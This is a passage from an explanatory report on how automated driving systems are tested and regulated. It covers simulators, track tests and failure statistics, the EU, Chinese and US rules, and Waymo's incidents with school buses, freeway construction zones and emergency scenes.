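| Started the conflict | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The perfect score in the first row is weak evidence of skill. Many of these crashes happened because somebody was speeding, drunk or ignoring a signal, and a system that obeys the rules never starts such crashes. The second row is more informative. Waymo's system avoided 82% of the crashes that another driver started, and in the three cases where it could not improve the outcome, another vehicle struck it from behind.

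In 2022, Waymo compared its driving system with NIEON, a model of an attentive human driver. When another road user started the conflict, NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% and Waymo's system reduced it by 93%.

All these scenarios come from human crashes, so they can't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make, such as braking hard for a picture of a pedestrian on a bus. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano et al., 2022) describes a wider Waymo programme that partly addresses this limitation. Its scenarios come from human crash data, Waymo's own test driving and experts who know the system's design. In each one, another road user starts a conflict that requires urgent braking or steering. Waymo runs the scenarios in simulation, using sensor data from test tracks and roads as well as synthetic data, and compares the system's collisions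 and serious injuries with those NIEON would have had. Waymo applied the method to its driverless services in Phoenix and San Francisco.

The design is good because it measures harm as well as collisions. However, Waymo again tested its own product with its own simulator and scenarios. It has good reason to want accurate results for internal use, since a simulator that overstated the system's safety would lead to crashes on the road. An authority still can't tell from the published totals whether the scenarios favoured the system. It could find out by writing scenarios that Waymo has not seen and watching them run.

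### How a simulator is itself tested

Engineers usually check a simulator's parts first. They compare simulated braking distances with measured ones, simulated sensor data with recordings of the same scene, and the speeds and gaps in simulated traffic with those on real roads. Then they run the same full scenarios in the simulator and on a track.

Small errors in parts of the simulation can reverse a test result. If the simulated brakes in the van test respond a tenth of a second faster than the real ones, the real car travels an extra 1.1 metres at 40 km/h before it starts to slow down. If the simulated car stops half a metre short of the dummy, the real one hits it at about 11 km/h. Search programs make this problem worse because they look for cases near the boundary between passing and failing, where such errors matter most. Some of the failures they find will come from faults in the simulator.

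In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont and colleagues (2020) ran the same scenarios in a simulator and then with a real car on a track in California. They found that 62.5% of the tests that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. False alarms waste time, but missing an unsafe test is more serious, and this happened in about one in 15 simulated passes. The study involved one car and a small number of runs, so these percentages won't apply to other simulators, but they suggest using simulation to choose track tests rather than to replace them.

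Different simulators can also give different results for the same test. Borg and colleagues (2021), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, ran the same scenarios for a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators. The two differed notably in which safety violations they revealed and in how the cars and pedestrians moved. Borg and colleagues recommend using more than one simulator, which reduces the risk of basing a safety case on the peculiarities of one.

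Testers can check a simulator's results for single scenarios by repeating them on a track. They cannot check a claim that the system fails once in a million encounters this way, because nobody can stage enough encounters to measure that rate. They can compare the simulated rates of more common events, such as hard braking or passing too close to a cyclist, with road data. Even if those rates match, testers have to assume that the simulator is equally accurate for crashes.

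Practitioners consider the credibility of simulators one of their main problems. The 21 participants in the review by Song and colleagues all worked at one carmaker. A small group there listed 12 open questions about testing, and five people rated them. The question of how to show that a simulator is credible scored 4.20 out of 5. Only two questions, both about testing end-to-end systems, scored higher, at 4.40 each.

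Song and colleagues then searched the literature for answers to those two questions and presented 17 papers to the practitioners, 16 of which were about generating dangerous scenarios. The practitioners liked methods that used real traffic data or looked for the hardest situation a car could still handle. They doubted the realism of others, such as one that altered individual pixels in the camera image. But they took seriously a method that put a misleading pattern on a pedestrian's clothes, because they had seen a perception system miss people because of the colour of their clothing.

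More mundane problems kept the company from adopting many of these methods. Several chain together so many tools that fitting them into its existing software would take a lot of work, and there is no common framework for comparing methods. Many of the company's scenarios are also still recordings that its engineers can't freely change, so a search program has nothing to vary.

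## Testing on closed courses and on supervised roads

A test on a closed course, or track, uses the car's real brakes, tyres and sensors, so it can reveal faults that a simulator leaves out. It is also slow, since a crew that needs ten minutes to run and reset each test can complete about 48 in an eight-hour day. Testers therefore use the track mainly for a small selection of the cases they have already simulated. They then let the car drive on public roads with a human ready to take over.

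### A track test from set-up to verdict

To stage the van test, a crew needs a dummy that the car can hit without damage and a way to start it moving at the right moment. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the equipment used at Mcity, a mock town for vehicle testing at the University of Michigan. The dummy child stands on a motorised platform so low and sturdy that a car can drive over it, and a larger platform carries a dummy car. Satellite receivers on the platforms and the car under test use corrections from a base station to measure positions to within a few centimetres.

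With this equipment, the van test would go as follows:

1. The crew parks the van, programs the dummy's path and records anything that affects braking, such as a wet surface.
2. The car approaches under the control of its own driving system. The testers cannot set its speed, so the platform follows the car's position and adjusts its own movement to match.
3. When the car is 25 metres away, the dummy moves out. At 40 km/h, the car would reach it in 2.25 seconds.
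4. The receivers record positions and speeds until the car stops or hits the dummy. From these the testers calculate the car's braking and the final gap or impact speed.
5. The crew discards the run if the conditions were wrong, for example because the dummy left a tenth of a second late.

Suppose the car starts braking at 7 m/s² 0.8 seconds after the dummy appears and stops 7.3 metres short of it. On the next run, the car brakes just as hard but starts after 1.5 seconds, and it hits the dummy at about 9 km/h. A neural network can respond differently to small changes in light or position, so the crew has to repeat the test. When a scenario needs a second full-size car, a driving robot can steer that car and press its pedals so that it cuts in at the same point every time.

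Liu and colleagues also tried the method on a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system. At about 20 mph, the Tesla faced five cases of a car turning left across its path and five of a child crossing away from a crosswalk, and it passed all ten. It received no signals from the test equipment and had to rely on its own sensors.

### What a clean record shows

The zero-failure calculation for road miles also works for independent runs of a concrete scenario. After n runs without a failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is

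p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate | Track time at ten minutes a run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Below 63% | 30 minutes |
| 10 | Below 26% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 30 | Below 9.5% | 5 hours |
| 300 | Below 1% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% | 500 hours |

These figures apply to one scenario at one speed and one gap. They may also be too favourable, because 30 runs in one afternoon with the same van, dummy and weather resemble one another more than 30 real encounters would.

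Repeated attempts weaken the evidence further. A car that fails one run in ten has only a 4% chance of passing all 30 runs, but if its maker may try the whole test ten times, the chance of passing at least once is 35%. An authority therefore needs to know about every attempt.

The measured distances contain more information than the pass-or-fail results. If a car stops about seven metres short of the dummy on all 30 runs, a small error in its braking is unlikely to cause a collision. But this applies only to failures that develop gradually. If the network doesn't detect the dummy at all, the car won't brake, and the distances from 30 good stops don't help predict that failure.

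### What the rules prescribe

The European Commission's 2022 regulation covers fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, as well as automated valet parking. The manufacturer must tell the approval authority which scenarios, methods and acceptance criteria it chose. Like Regulation No. 185, the regulation requires normal, critical and failure scenarios, and the critical ones include heavy rain and low sun shining into the cameras. The authority, or a testing organisation acting for it, then assesses the system against the regulation's technical requirements. As adopted, the regulation compares the system's risk with that of "a manually driven vehicle" in similar situations, without specifying a careful driver. The EU has since amended it, and the current version dates from March 2026.

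Under Regulation No. 185, the authority runs its own tests to check claims in the manufacturer's safety case. Under the interpretation suggested in the European Commission's *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026), the assessor selects the scenarios and may consult the system description and the safety claims to do so. The scenarios may lie inside the car's operational design domain, at its boundary or outside it. If a car isn't designed for snow, an assessor could check that automated driving won't start on a snowy track. The tests may also be virtual if the simulator can handle the scenario, but an assessor who relies on the manufacturer's simulator will repeat any errors in it.

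China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems is final but will not apply until July 2027. It replaces a recommended standard from 2024, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must test in simulation, on closed courses and on roads. Assessors then examine the company's safety management and safety documents, and third-party organisations run confirmatory tests using all three methods.

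The procedures for these tests come from three voluntary standards. The track standard, GB/T 41798-2022, sets out the test process, methods and passing conditions (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Interpretation of the National Standard GB/T 41798-2022*). A draft for Beijing, the Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation's *Technical specification for closed test site of intelligent connected vehicle*, gives an idea of what track tests cover. It includes responses to traffic signals, obstacles, pedestrians and other vehicles, emergency avoidance, human takeover, and methods for testing at night and in special weather.

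China may add a separate test on traffic law. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of language models, describes a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law. The revision would require an automated vehicle to pass a traffic-rules test at a qualified institution before its maker could get permission to produce or import it. A draft of the test method went out for comment in September 2026. In November, a standards committee published draft guidance on testing end-to-end systems, with comments due by 10 December.

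### Michigan's two-part assessment

Liu and colleagues propose that an independent tester give every automated car two tests. Their "driver licensing test" checks basic skills in known situations, and their "driving intelligence test" estimates how often the car crashes in ordinary traffic. They tried both on Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of Mcity.

The licensing test has 14 scenarios, which represent 71.5% of crashes in the kind of city driving the researchers studied. For the cut-in scenario, they calculated how hard the car would have to brake in each possible case and compared this with human braking in 11,701 recorded cut-ins. They dropped cases that required almost no braking or harder braking than any recorded driver had managed. This leaves out the trivial and impossible tests that Li and colleagues warn about.

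Each case runs three times. One collision in any run fails the case, and one failed case fails the whole test. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios:

| Scenario | Cases | Cases with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 46 | 14 |
| Following another car | 40 | 0 |
| A car going the same way drifts out of its lane | 46 | 7 |
| An oncoming car drifts into the lane | 51 | 51 |
| Going straight while another car turns left | 57 | 21 |
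| Turning left | 53 | 0 |
| Going straight while another car turns right | 72 | 39 |
| Turning right | 37 | 11 |
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 26 |
| Pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 0 |
| Merging into a roundabout | 40 | 0 |
| Another car merges into the roundabout | 74 | 55 |
| Vehicle stopped partly in the lane | 84 | 0 |
| Traffic signal | 40 | 0 |

Autoware received the exact position of every object, so perception errors can't explain these collisions. In one case the pedestrian was 14.7 metres away and the researchers rated the risk as low, but Autoware braked late, at no more than 2.5 m/s², and hit the pedestrian. However, the other road users held a constant speed and never reacted. A real oncoming driver might have swerved back in time.

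The pass rule is lenient on any single case but strict over the whole test. A car that fails a particular case one time in ten has a 73% chance of passing all three runs of that case. But the 14 scenarios contain 723 cases, or 2,169 runs, and a car that failed only one run in 1,000 would pass the whole test just 11% of the time. An authority that adopted the rule would have to decide whether it wanted to reject such a car.

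For the driving intelligence test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of the simulated town among drivers who sometimes overlooked a signal or another car. The simulator used the accelerated method from the group's earlier work. Autoware's estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3 per million miles in Michigan's crash records.

That ratio is only a rough estimate. The simulator counted even contacts below 5 mph, many of which would never appear in crash records, while the researchers excluded laps where the car got stuck. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real figure, but the researchers had used the same records to set how often those drivers made mistakes. These problems are still unlikely to explain a thousandfold difference.

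The laps also revealed faults that the 14 scenarios had missed. In one roundabout, Autoware stopped permanently if another car edged in at a particular position, and its developers fixed the fault after hearing of it. At an intersection, Autoware stopped for a car that was facing a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic signals.

The team then drove a real Lincoln running Autoware around the empty track among virtual cars. When a virtual car ran a red light, the Lincoln braked but still hit it, and nobody was in danger. This method can test real brakes and steering in heavy simulated traffic. It doesn't test perception if the software receives the virtual cars' positions directly, as it did here.

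### Supervised testing on public roads

On public roads, a self-driving car encounters people and situations that no tester arranged. Companies usually need a permit to test there, and often a safety driver at the wheel who takes over when necessary. Draft 2026 rules from the Xiamen Bureau of Industry and Information Technology distinguish between road testing, trial trips with passengers or goods, and trial commercial service, all on designated roads. The traffic police issue temporary number plates to the test cars.

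The supervisor may also work remotely. Under rules Shanghai published in November 2026, each remote safety officer watches one car by default and up to three with approval, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. The company must send staff within 15 minutes if a driverless car breaks down in traffic, and must suspend testing after certain serious crashes.

A safety driver protects the public only while paying attention, which is difficult when the car rarely makes a mistake. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, after its safety driver had been looking at a phone. Supervision also makes test results harder to interpret, because a low crash rate may be due to the safety driver rather than the car.

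This is why people turned to disengagements, the occasions when the human takes over. California began requiring companies to report them in the 2010s, and journalists have often used the figures to rank companies. But the count depends heavily on the instructions to the safety drivers. Suppose two companies each test identical software for 100,000 miles, and in each test the software makes two mistakes that would cause a crash and hesitates harmlessly 50 times. One company tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and reports 52 disengagements. The other tells them to wait until a crash looks likely, and reports two. The second company's record looks 26 times better, even though it uses the same software and its instructions are more dangerous.

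A company can also lower its takeover count by testing on quiet roads, and the count omits mistakes that nobody noticed. A simulation of what would have happened if the human had not taken over is more informative. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Schwall and colleagues at Waymo did this for about 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix. They counted 18 real contacts with other road users or objects, and another 29 that the simulation predicted would have happened if the safety driver had not intervened. The real contacts alone would have made the software look much safer than it was, though the total of 47 depends on the accuracy of Waymo's own simulator.

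### The planned American standards

NHTSA has begun to plan a test of how an ADS drives. The federal rulemaking agenda lists the project as RIN 2127-AM99. NHTSA expects to identify behavioural competencies and assess them with tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". It also intends to choose measures that predict and track the safety outcomes linked to each competency.

Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to slow down or stop for school buses, as Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, so stopping for a school bus is an obvious candidate for a closed-course test. A tester could park a bus with its red lights flashing, vary the car's direction of approach and the time of day, and measure where the car stops. Because a network's response can vary, the standard would also have to set the number of runs. If it required five runs without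 a failure, a car that failed to stop one time in ten would still pass 59% of the time.

The project is at an early stage. The agenda scheduled an advance notice for October 2026, which asks for comments before the agency proposes any rule. There was no sign of it by early November. NHTSA's newest proposal on automated vehicles at that time dealt with lamps and manual controls, according to Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*. Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* reports that the agency has also started a three-year, $5 million partnership with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an affiliate of SAE International, to gather data and create a national performance standard. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, told Stillman that the agency wants to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

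### Training to the test

Once a test is public, developers can train for it. A company could simulate the published van test thousands of times, retrain its network on the failures and stop as soon as the car passes. The car might then brake for a dummy at 25 metres and 40 km/h without having improved at 30 metres and 45 km/h. The end-to-end systems that passed hard cases and failed easier ones show that this could happen.

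A self-driving car can behave more safely on a test track than on the road even if nobody cheats. A network trained on many track recordings might learn to brake for the platform under a child dummy, and then fail to brake for a real child. Cheating is also possible. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less during it, and a self-driving car that tracks its own position could detect a test track even more easily.

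Training for a test is harmless, and even useful, if the test covers the whole skill. A company that trains its car on every plausible combination of van, gap and speed has made the car safer. Testers can encourage this by publishing the scenario and its ranges but choosing the exact values at random on the day of the test. If a car handles the published examples but fails in 20% of the range, 14 random runs have a 96% chance of including at least one failure. If it fails in only 1% of the range, the chance drops to 13%. Random traffic, as in Michigan's second test, makes memorising even harder because the situations arise from the car's own driving.

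Hidden scenarios can also reveal weaknesses that the published scenarios miss. But once a company has failed a hidden scenario, it is no longer hidden, so the authority needs a steady supply of new ones. The authority also has to show that a competent and careful driver would have passed, or companies will reasonably object to being judged by a rule they could not have known.

China requires third-party testers, which makes it harder for a company to repeat a test quietly until it passes or to report only its good runs. The testers are less independent if the manufacturer chooses and pays them, and the result is still predictable if the test is. China's standard introduces a unified system of test scenarios, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, and 18 vehicle manufacturers helped to draft the standard. The manufacturers'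 expertise is useful, but they will also know the test very well.

Secret tests would be hardest to reconcile with the American system, in which manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Morrison wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements", and no company can certify that its car passes a test it hasn't seen. Choosing test values at random from a published range would suit this system better. NHTSA could require the car to pass at every value in the range and then test it at any of them. The company would know exactly what it had to meet and would still have to prepare for the whole range.

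## Finding and handling edge cases

On public roads, a self-driving car will meet situations that its testers never staged. An edge case is a rare or unusual situation that the developers did not adequately design, train or test the system for. People disagree about what counts as one. After a Waymo robotaxi drove around a stopped school bus in September 2025, the company's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the incident an "edge case", as Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. In July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers about driverless cars that had driven into active emergency scenes and said that such scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'"

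The term "edge case" covers three kinds of problem. A rare event is something few drivers ever see, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. An unusual combination consists of things that are each common, such as a green light and a police officer holding up a hand to stop traffic. A weak spot is an ordinary thing that the car's neural network handles badly, such as a white lorry that it mistakes for sky.

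Driving more miles soon reveals a weak spot in a common situation, but may never produce a particular rare event. A simulator can generate unusual combinations if somebody specifies the elements to combine. By Koopman's heavy-tail argument, rare events may be too numerous to fix one at a time, so the car also needs a safe way to respond to things it does not recognise.

### The find-and-fix cycle

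Developers deal with most edge cases by first finding them in their fleet's driving logs. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in autumn 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). At 25 mph that is 80,000 hours of driving, far too much for people to watch. Software can pick out events such as hard braking, near misses and calls for remote help. But this search can miss mistakes made during smooth driving. For example, a car may pass a stopped school bus without any of these events.

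Reviewers then label the selected moments and decide what the car should have done, and engineers rebuild each scene in a simulator until the software fails in the same way. Reviewers can misidentify the cause of a failure. If a car hits a traffic cone at dusk, a reviewer may blame the poor light when the real problem was that the cone lay on its side. Adding hundreds of dusk scenes would then not fix the problem.

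Developers can fix a failure in an edge case by retraining the network or adding a rule. Retraining on similar scenes may improve how the network handles that kind of situation, but it can also change the network's behaviour in others. A rule such as "never pass a school bus with flashing red lights" is easy to read and check, but it still depends on the perception network to detect the lights, and it can conflict with other rules.

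After a repair, engineers rerun the old tests to see whether it has broken anything, a practice called regression testing. This catches new faults only in situations the tests already cover. The old tests also become easier to pass over time, because developers have repeatedly repaired the software against them.

Finally, the company releases the new version, usually to a few cars first. Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week, 5% of its cars get the update, and the update contains a fault that appears once in a million miles. Those cars drive 100,000 miles in the first week, so the fault has only about a 10% chance of appearing before the company extends the release to more cars.

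### School buses

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and continued down the road past the other side of the bus. NHTSA learned of this from a media report, opened an investigation in October, and judged it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

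Encounters with stopped school buses are clearly foreseeable. All 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have long had features that keep them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the system sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car out of its way.

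A routine update created the fault, and the tests before release did not catch it. A test with a stationary school bus might well have missed it too. Waymo links 12 police citations over seven weeks to the fault, and says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If that meant 2,000 a week at the time, there was one citation for about every 1,200 encounters. At that rate, a crew that staged 300 typical encounters would have had more than a 75% chance of seeing no failure. The true chance would have been lower, because cameras and police surely missed some violations. A test designed to make the software treat the car as blocking the bus would have found the fault much sooner, but someone would first have had to suspect that the new prediction method could interact with an old courtesy feature.

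Once engineers identified the fault in October, the repair was quick. A safety committee decided on 30 October to release a correction outside the normal schedule, and all 3,067 affected cars had it by 17 November. Waymo filed the formal recall in December.

Waymo's repair did not end the violations. On 1 December, a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus that had been flashing its red lights for almost a minute, according to the school district's police chief in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025). It was the district's 20th citation of Waymo that school year. Since Waymo attributes only 12 citations to the fault it repaired, at least eight of the 20 probably had other causes.

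On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote human helper the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account comes from the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus.

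Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that there had been no collisions and that the company was confident its cars were better around school buses than human drivers, who had been committing more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin (CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). Waymo may be right, but comparing total violations can't establish this, because Austin has far more human drivers than robotaxis. Regulation No. 185 also sets the standard at a competent and careful driver, who would not commit these violations. Waymo refused the district's request to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses.

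In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after the repair. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The lack of citations is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time.

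### Freeway construction zones

Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025. At the launch, its software engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, said construction and police activity can be different on freeways, as Baron reports, and both later caused trouble.

In April 2026 six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until its operations had better information about closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones and into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo reported in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), that the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

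Waymo says its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Thirteen failures are a tiny share of that, though many of those zones must be on city streets, where speeds are lower. The clustering of the failures matters more than the total. Seven cars with the same software went wrong in similar ways on one day, so their failures were not independent.

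Waymo stopped its freeway service again in May, and in June it recalled 3,871 cars to update their software. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car if it might already be inside one. Waymo also arranged for more remote assistance, and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

The repair lasted a little over four months, as far as the public record shows. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the next day another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it.

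On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the construction zone incidents had come after earlier restrictions and corrections (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day but continued freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). The company said the construction zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions and called them "largely isolated incidents". To have the ban lifted, Waymo must satisfy the department that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

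### First responders

In its July letter, which named no company, NHTSA described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police, firefighters and ambulances. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency" and summoned developers to explain their solutions by the end of the month.

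The industry had known about the problem for years. In June 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, then a Waymo rival, stopped in the street a block from a mass shooting in San Francisco, and emergency vehicles had to go around it, according to Streetsblog California (2023). More recently, a Waymo car drove through a police standoff in Los Angeles while officers had their guns drawn (FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*).

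Tests may have missed self-driving cars' trouble at emergency scenes partly because many scenarios come from crash records, and a car that blocks a fire engine has not crashed. Streetsblog USA makes the same point about crash statistics. Emergency scenes also combine familiar things in unusual ways. The network may have processed images of cones, flashing lights and people in the road thousands of times, but seldom all at once with a hose across the street and an officer whose gestures contradict the traffic signal.

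There has been no single fix to evaluate, because Waymo's June software improved the response to emergency vehicles only when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. The November encounter with the Highway Patrol shows that the wider problem remained.

California has concentrated on getting a car out of the way once it has caused an obstruction. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer an emergency phone line within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official message. Senate Bill 1246, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September, adds further duties from July 2028, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026):

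- Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California.
- The company must immediately send a local technician, who can move or tow the car, when one of its cars blocks traffic or emergency access.
- The company must report its response times to the state every quarter.
- Cities and counties can seek up to $10,000 per vehicle if a car blocks emergency work for more than 30 minutes.

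These rules should shorten obstructions. But the penalty is weak, because a car can hold up an ambulance for ten minutes, long enough that a patient could die, and stay below the limit. None of the rules requires a company to show in advance that its car recognises an emergency scene. NHTSA's planned performance standards could add that requirement.

### Why rarity does not explain these failures

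Any learner driver's handbook covers school buses, roadworks and ambulances. In several of these cases, the car detected the hazard but responded wrongly. It stopped for the school bus, then gave more weight to keeping out of the bus's way than to staying stopped. On the freeway, it sometimes put avoiding other hazards ahead of staying out of a closed lane. In a third recall, over flooded roads, Waymo reported that a car on a faster road might slow down but not stop when it detected a lane too flooded to cross (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). A coverage report could list "school bus", "construction zone" and "standing water" as tested without revealing any of these faults, because each depends on how the system weighs one aim against another.

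Uber was already testing its software on public roads when one of its cars killed a woman in Tempe in 2018. The situation resembled the van test, but without a van. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded her previous path with each switch, so it could not predict that she would keep crossing. Uber's engineers had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

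Mawakana's use of "edge case" is easier to defend if it means that the car rarely fails rather than that the situation is rare. A fleet that drives millions of miles will sometimes fail even at things it does well, and Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco says the data still show that automated cars are safer than human drivers. But he also says, in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), that a car that identifies everything on the road often "can't understand context". A low failure rate is also less reassuring if the failures continue after an authority has asked for a repair.

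Developers and regulators may disagree about when a test situation begins. On 23 January 2026, a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo says that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that by its own model an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison starts when the child appears, but a careful driver might already have been going slower. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that NHTSA is also investigating how the car should behave near a school at drop-off time, including its speed.

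### Defences for a case nobody foresaw

For situations that no engineer has thought of, developers rely on general defences.

The simplest way to handle an edge case is to narrow the ODD, as Waymo did when it stopped driving on freeways. This works only if the company can tell where the danger is and keep its cars away from it. As an interim remedy for the flooding problem, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, and all affected cars had these changes by 20 April 2026 (*Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026)). In May, its cars still encountered floodwater during flash flooding in Atlanta, and one had to be recovered. Narrowing the ODD also costs money, which may be why Waymo was unwilling to stop driving in Austin during school hours.

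A second defence is software that detects unfamiliar input. It may check how confident the network is, compare the outputs of several networks trained separately, or measure how much the current scene differs from the training data. All of these methods can fail. For example, a network can be confident and wrong, and networks trained on the same data can share a mistake.

False alarms are the practical difficulty. In the earlier example, a fleet of 1,000 cars had 200,000 encounters a day, of which 100 were of a new kind. A detector that caught 95% of the new encounters and raised a false alarm in 1% of the familiar ones would produce 95 correct alarms and about 2,000 false ones each day. Around 21 of every 22 alarms would be false, so a car that stopped for each one would itself become a hazard.

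Published results are mixed. Chan and colleagues' 2021 benchmark *SegmentMeIfYouCan* uses road photographs that contain unexpected objects such as animals. A simple confidence check set to catch 95% of the pixels belonging to these objects also flagged about 70% of the ordinary pixels. Specialised methods have since reduced that to below 10%, which is still a lot of false alarms. The scores come from still photographs, so they do not show whether a detector in a moving car would flag an object in time. No such detector would have helped with the original school bus fault, because that fault did not arise from difficulty recognising objects.

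Once a car detects that it is in difficulty, its fallback takes over. The Cruise crash of October 2023 showed how a fallback can go wrong. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The car therefore pulled over, as it usually would, and dragged the woman about 20 feet. Pulling over is reasonable after most collisions, but it was unsafe with a person under the car. Cruise lost its permits for public service and for driverless testing, according to the California State Assembly.

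A stop that is safe for one car can cause harm when a whole fleet does it. During a power cut in San Francisco in 2025, hundreds of Waymo cars stopped and caused gridlock, according to School Transportation News' *Autonomous Vehicle Implications* (2026). A car tested alone at one dark traffic light would probably have passed by stopping.

The last defence against edge cases is a remote human helper, who looks at what the car's cameras show and answers a question or approves a plan, usually without steering the car. Senator Edward Markey, who questioned seven companies about remote assistance in early 2026, accepts that it may be an important safeguard. But the companies' standards for staff qualifications and connection delays varied widely, and they refused to tell him how often helpers step in (Markey (2026)). Without those figures, an authority cannot tell how much of a car's good record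 is due to its helpers.

Helpers who mostly see false alarms may also stop looking closely, and a widespread emergency can produce more requests than they can answer. SB 1246 will require enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions, but that won't prevent wrong answers. An assessor could test the helpers as well as the car by showing them recorded school bus encounters and counting their mistakes. If they wrongly let the car pass a stopped bus one time in 100, and the fleet sent them 200 such cases a week, about two cars a week would pass a bus while children were getting on or off.

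## Checking the verdict against crash records

Once an ADS carries the public, every trip is also a black-box test, in situations supplied by real traffic. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. To compare that record with human driving, an analyst has to count the crashes and miles, estimate how often human drivers crash on the same roads, adjust for crashes that people never report, and calculate how much of the difference could be due to chance.

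### What companies have to report

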